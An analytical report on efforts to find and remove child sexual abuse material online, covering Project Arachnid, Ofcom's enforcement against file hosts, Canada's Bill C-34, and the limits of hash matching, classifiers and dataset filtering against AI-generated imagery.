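One objection is that C3P has the age wrong. A company often can't tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19, and if it removes the picture it may be deleting an adult's lawful photograph. C3P answers that it labels an image of an older adolescent as CSAM only after someone has confirmed that the person was under 18 when it was taken. It also complains that such arguments use up analysts' time while the image stays online. C3P will usually know more about an individual file than the company does, so the sensible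 default is to hide the file first and argue afterwards. C3P recommends roughly this, and would also require sites that carry sexual content to establish the age and consent of everyone shown. But a company that defers to C3P on every file needs some way to correct mistakes, and C3P's eight recommendations to governments don't include an appeal for the person whose picture is removed.

Companies that rent out servers object that they can't see their customers' files, for example when a customer runs an encrypted service, and so can't stop the same images from returning. C3P responds by pointing to the contract terms it already recommends, which could cover scanning, moderators and removal deadlines. It wants the law to require such terms at every company in the chain, because abusive sites can move to any company without them. C3P also wants hosting companies to be financially liable for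 what their customers distribute once the hosts have been told about it.

This answer works well for an ordinary image host that rents its servers. It works less well for encrypted storage, where the company renting the servers can't read the files either, so a contract requiring scanning would in practice forbid the service. It also does little about "bulletproof" hosting companies, which ignore the authorities and often operate from countries with weak laws. Barker and colleagues concede that only closer international cooperation is likely to reach these companies.

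The remaining objection is that C3P asks companies to remove material that isn't illegal. C3P points to companies' own rules and also wants governments to write the harmful-abusive category into law. Besides pictures, its proposed list includes sexual comments about an image of a child and the release of a child's personal information.

The companies have a stronger case here than C3P allows, because some of these images are harmful only in certain contexts. A family's swimwear photograph has the same hash on the family's social media account as on a site that sexualises children, so a platform that blocked every match automatically could delete the family's original. Someone has to check the context, and small hosts lack the staff to do that. Up to at least 2020, the dispute concerned few files, because nearly all the files Arachnid targeted were CSAM.

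### What the law now requires

C3P can only ask hosts to remove material, but Britain's regulator, Ofcom, can now compel them to act. The Online Safety Act applies to file hosts anywhere that have links to the United Kingdom, and its duties on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025. Ofcom's *File-storage and file-sharing* (2025) explains that a host must assess the risk that people will use it for illegal content, and that Ofcom will normally treat any host that accepts images or videos as high risk for CSAM. High-risk hosts of every size should run perceptual hash matching on files that users share publicly, or find another way to meet the duty. Ofcom also expects human review of matches and an appeals process for wrongful removals. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) describes a further duty, in force from 7 April 2026, to report any abuse material a service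 detects to the National Crime Agency.

C3P was one of the organisations that helped Ofcom identify the riskiest hosts. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025) reports that Ofcom began investigating seven small hosts in June 2025, and that by April 2026 six of them had become unavailable in Britain and Ofcom had closed their cases. It also reports that three other hosts avoided investigation by introducing perceptual hash matching after Ofcom raised concerns. Ofcom's *Mega's compliance assurances in respect of Transfer.it* (2026) describes a similar outcome for Mega, a larger company, whose case Ofcom closed in August 2026.

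The adoption of hash matching by three hosts is probably a better result than the disappearance of six others. For four of those six, Ofcom reports only that the owners made them unavailable to users in Britain, which does little for a child whose image is on the site if people elsewhere can still open it. Two of the hosts under investigation were redirecting their users to another file host, which later became one of the three to adopt hash matching. Ofcom had to follow the users there, much as C3P had followed the Trichan forums from host to host.

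Enforcement can be slow, as the case of the seventh host shows. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that in December 2025 Ofcom fined the host £20,000 for ignoring two requests for information, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. That comes to £26,000 at most. The latest step on record is a revised provisional notice about the host's risk assessment, dated 29 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications issued revised provisional notice of contravention*).

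Evidence from C3P also led Ofcom to open an investigation of the messaging service Telegram in April 2026. Telegram "categorically" denied the accusations, according to Three FM's *Ofcom investigating alleged sharing of child sexual abuse material on Telegram*, and said that its detection algorithms had "virtually eliminated" the public spread of such material since 2018. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, published on 16 November 2026, announced new rules requiring sites and apps to introduce stronger measures against CSAM.

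Canada is further behind, having introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, only in June 2026. On 5 December the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). It would create a Digital Safety Commission and place a duty of care on large social media platforms, major AI chatbots and possibly pornography sites. The digital rights group OpenMedia supports that duty, which it summarises in *Fix Bill C-34* as requiring reasonable steps against illegal content. It objects to the bill's ban on social media accounts for under-16s and to the age checks this would bring for everyone.

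The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) is campaigning for the bill. Its *Get Involved* page urges Canadians to write to their members of parliament, and cites Arachnid's notices to more than 1,500 providers in nearly 100 countries. But few of the obscure hosts in Arachnid's records seem likely to fall under the bill unless the committee widens it. The extension that the responsible minister, Marc Miller, has publicly suggested would cover big gaming platforms such as Roblox.

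## What hash matching can and cannot do about AI-generated material

Removal notices and legal duties on hosts only help once someone has recognised an image as abuse material. Hash matching automatically recognises images that an analyst has already assessed, but generative AI can produce any number of images that no analyst has seen. Matching can still help against AI-generated CSAM because some of the images involved are old.

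| Image | Does matching find it? |
|---|---|
| A known abuse image inside an AI training dataset | Yes, if someone checks the dataset |
| An AI-generated image that an analyst has assessed and people are now reposting | Yes, if its hash is on the list in use |
| A known image that someone has altered with AI | Sometimes, depending on how much has changed |
| A newly generated image | No |

### Known images in training data

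Image generators learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, which developers often gather from the open web with automatic tools. Those tools can pick up abuse images too. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) looked for such images in LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion pictures that the non-profit LAION had published for AI research. Developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

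David Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, first used PhotoDNA to check links that LAION's software had marked as unsafe. His team could not lawfully view the images, so he sent the matches to C3P through Shield, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). He also searched the dataset for pictures similar to the confirmed ones. He found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The study calls its result a significant undercount, partly because hash lists are incomplete and many of the linked images had already gone offline.

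LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) explains that it already held exact hashes of the images, computed in early 2023. It compared these with about 16 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), as well as a list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links without having to open any of them.

LAION's own numbers give reason to doubt its claim that 2,236 is an upper bound on the links to known material and refutes talk of many thousands. C3P's list matched 1,129 entries and the IWF's matched 18, so at least 1,089 of the removed links, nearly half, matched only Thiel's list. Some of those may be suspected images that nobody confirmed. Others may be altered copies or new images, which exact matching against the hotlines' lists would miss, and the parts of the dataset that Thiel didn't examine could contain more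 of both. LAION is probably right, though, that many of the links it removed were already dead.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel praised the new version but also wanted those models withdrawn. The AI company Runway took down one older model that week.

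C3P published a similar audit of its own, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, in October 2025. It covered NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult websites. Researchers use the collection to build software that detects nudity. C3P combined image matching with manual review and found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be CSAM or harmful-abusive material. More than 120 showed victims who had already been identified or were known to C3P.

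That is about one image in a thousand for NudeNet, against one confirmed image in nearly six million for LAION-5B. The two rates aren't comparable, because Thiel checked only a small part of LAION-5B, and NudeNet consists largely of the kind of pictures where abuse images are likely to turn up. Both rates are also minimums, since Thiel's check was partial and C3P searched NudeNet only for abuse material it already knew about.

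The NudeNet dataset had been available for download since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of 50 that C3P examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. After C3P sent a notice, the images were no longer available from the website that distributed the dataset, but a notice can't remove copies that researchers have already downloaded.

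So matching works well here, and the problem with both datasets was that nobody had adequately checked them before release. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends checking every future collection against lists of known material, which is easier than trying to withdraw a dataset after thousands of people have copied it.

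### AI images that analysts have already assessed

Hashing works the same way on AI-generated images as on photographs, so matching can find more copies of an AI-generated image once its hash is on a list.

Whether AI images get onto the hash lists depends on each list's policy. Interpol's baseline, as defined in 2018, required a real child, so a company that relied on it alone would have missed AI images, though the definition may have changed since. British law treats an AI image that looks like a photograph as a photograph, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* confirms that such images go on the foundation's main hash list. Drawings and other obviously artificial images go on a separate list.

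Jacques Marcoux, C3P's research director, told Future of Good that C3P treats AI-generated CSAM with the same severity and urgency as other CSAM. This implies that a confirmed AI-generated image enters Arachnid's database like any other.

However, hash matching may help less with AI-generated images than with photographs. A hash saves analysts work each time a copy turns up, and some photographs of abuse have circulated for many years. Someone with an image generator has less need to repost old files. The IWF sees creators produce large sets of images of the same child, and each sufficiently different picture needs its own hash.

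### Known images altered with AI

People also use AI to change existing abuse images. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, such as those in the altered copies on the Trichan forums. An AI-edited image that looks much like the original should usually still match it, but one that shows a substantially different scene probably won't, even if a person could still recognise the child.

It is unclear how much AI can alter a known image before hash matching misses it. Project Arachnid says only that its close matching covers images with "minor modifications", and C3P appears to have published no test of PhotoDNA on AI-altered copies. C3P or the IWF could lawfully run such a test, and companies would learn from it how much of this material they can expect to catch.

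When the original is an innocent photograph, the altered version is a new image for the purposes of hash matching. This kind of abuse seems to be growing. Desai (2026), in *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*, reports a warning from C3P's tipline that people who extort teenagers increasingly make fakes from ordinary pictures, often a profile photo, instead of first pressuring the victim for explicit ones.

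### Newly generated images

Neither kind of hash will normally match a newly generated image, but Arachnid can still send the image to an analyst by queuing suspect media from sites that host known CSAM.

This route starts from sites with known material, so a site that carried only new AI images would not qualify until someone reported it or an analyst confirmed one of its images elsewhere. The IWF has also found commercial services that generate images for each user on request, and a crawler that visits public pages is unlikely to find those images.

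The other weakness is the long review queue. An AI-generated image that waits months for an analyst can spread in the meantime, just as a photograph can.

A teenage victim who has a copy of a fake can report it, and a hotline can then hash that exact file without waiting for a crawler to find it. In Britain, children had sent more reports of faked or manipulated images of themselves to the Report Remove service by early October 2026 than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Reporting by victims doesn't help when the victim has never seen the image, or when the child is fictional.

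Arachnid probably still can't tell AI-generated images from authentic ones without human review. Marcoux said it couldn't, apparently in early 2026, and Project Arachnid's overview, which includes figures for July 2026, describes exact and perceptual hashing but mentions no detector for AI images.

Human reviewers can't always tell whether an image is AI-generated either. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), chief executive Kerry Smith writes that analysts can often identify an AI image only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never happened. This uncertainty hardly affects removal, since C3P wants both kinds of image taken down. It matters much more to the police, who could spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist, or dismiss a photograph of a real child as a fake.

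### How much AI-generated material there is

The most detailed counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives figures for 2025 and a two-year total of 15,036 images and videos. Subtracting the 2025 figures from that total gives the 2024 figures for all items and for images.

| Realistic AI-generated CSAM assessed by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
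|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | not given |
| Images and videos | 7,007 | 8,029 | not given |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | not given |
| Images only | 6,994 | 4,586 | 6,310 |

In 2025, videos of AI-generated CSAM rose about 265-fold, reports rose two and a half times, and the total rose by about 14%, while images fell by a third. The headline of Gioino (2026), *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*, is true only of videos.

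The IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, but 2025 was a low year for images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in the IWF's annual data. The total for the first half of 2026 was also nearly as high as that for all of 2024, which still suggests substantial growth.

None of these counts measures how common the material is. The IWF says its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. A single report can also lead to many files (about 16 on average in 2025), so a few large collections could move the annual total. The IWF's analysts think some creators switched from images to video when new video models became freely available in 2025, which would explain the fall in images, but the IWF doesn't record such switches.

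Better technology may also lower the recorded number of AI-generated images. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that the IWF labels an item as AI-generated if, for example, it contains obvious mistakes. As generators make fewer mistakes, analysts will probably record more AI-generated images as ordinary photographs. AI-generated files made up 1% of the abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, but the true share could be higher.

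Arachnid appears to have published no count of AI-generated material. The nearest figure from C3P is for its tipline. *Police and child protection agency say parents need to know* (Canadian Centre for Child Protection, 2024) reports that the tipline had processed close to 4,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of children in the previous year. That figure reflects what people reported to one country's tipline and does not measure what the crawler finds.

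### Classifiers for unseen images

A classifier is software that estimates from a picture's content how likely it is to be abuse material. It can flag previously unseen pictures, which makes it the most obvious complement to hash matching. It also makes far more mistakes than an exact hash, and how much those mistakes matter depends on where a company uses the classifier.

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. These rates are hypothetical. The table shows what would happen if the classifier scanned a million files.

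| Share of files that are abuse images | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 300,000 | 6,667 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The middle row is close to the share of abuse images that C3P found in NudeNet. On an ordinary image host, where abuse images are presumably much rarer, almost every flag would be false, and automatic removal notices would mostly target lawful pictures. On a site devoted to abuse, nearly all of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Arachnid's queue contains files from sites that host known CSAM, so a classifier could be quite useful for deciding which files analysts review first. Analysts would still judge each file, and a low score should delay a file's review rather than remove it from the queue.

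LAION's experience supports this caution. It filtered LAION-5B before release, but concluded after the audit that current filters "alone are not reliable enough" to keep CSAM out of such datasets. For the cleaned version, it also removed about 65 million entries that automatic filters had flagged, or roughly 29,000 for every link that matched a hash. Losing that many entries does little harm to a dataset of 5.5 billion, but a company that deleted its customers' photographs at that rate would soon drive those customers away.

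Building a good classifier is also hard because few organisations can lawfully hold the images needed to train and test it. The NudeNet audit shows the risk of using scraped pictures instead. The IWF has legal permission to keep abuse images and says it has long helped technology companies train safety tools. Working through such an organisation seems much safer than assembling another dataset from the web.

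### Stopping generation at the source

The methods described so far act only after someone has made an image. Developers can also try to prevent their models from making such images, starting by removing known abuse images from the training data. This is worth doing for the victims' sake. Thiel warned that repeated images of the same child can reinforce a model's ability to reproduce that child's likeness.

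Removing known abuse images from a model's training data won't by itself prevent the model from generating new ones, because it can combine things it has learned separately. A stricter proposal is to remove all pictures of children. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* describes a 2026 study, led by the computer scientist Ana-Maria Cretu, which found that even this stricter filtering gives limited protection and that people can get around it.

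Testing a model before release checks more directly whether it can produce abuse images. Such a test may itself create an illegal image, so testers need legal authority. The British government is introducing a power for designated bodies, such as the IWF, to test models. But the IWF notes that the law doesn't require companies to test their models before release or to share the results, and in October 2026 it was still calling for binding rules.

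Tests are most useful for models that run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can fix faults after release. A developer can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download, and users can retrain those copies to remove safeguards. Testing such a model before release is therefore more important, but a good result gives less assurance.

The European Union has gone further with an AI Act prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines, it bans AI systems specifically intended to generate or manipulate CSAM. It also covers a general-purpose system if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get CSAM from it without significant technical modification and the developer has not put adequate safeguards in place. The Act also prohibits intentionally using any AI system to generate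 or manipulate CSAM. National law can exempt authorised testing and certain criminal investigations.

The condition about safeguards is probably the most valuable part, because a developer can no longer defend a careless release in the EU by saying it never intended the system for abuse. The rule's effect will depend largely on what regulators accept as "adequate" and how they treat models that users have modified. On 5 December the rule had been in force for three days, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

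INHOPE points out that the prohibition also does not remove anything already online. In the EU, companies that voluntarily look for such material rely on a temporary legal framework, which lawmakers reinstated in July 2026. It expires on 3 April 2028, and negotiations on a permanent regulation are still under way.
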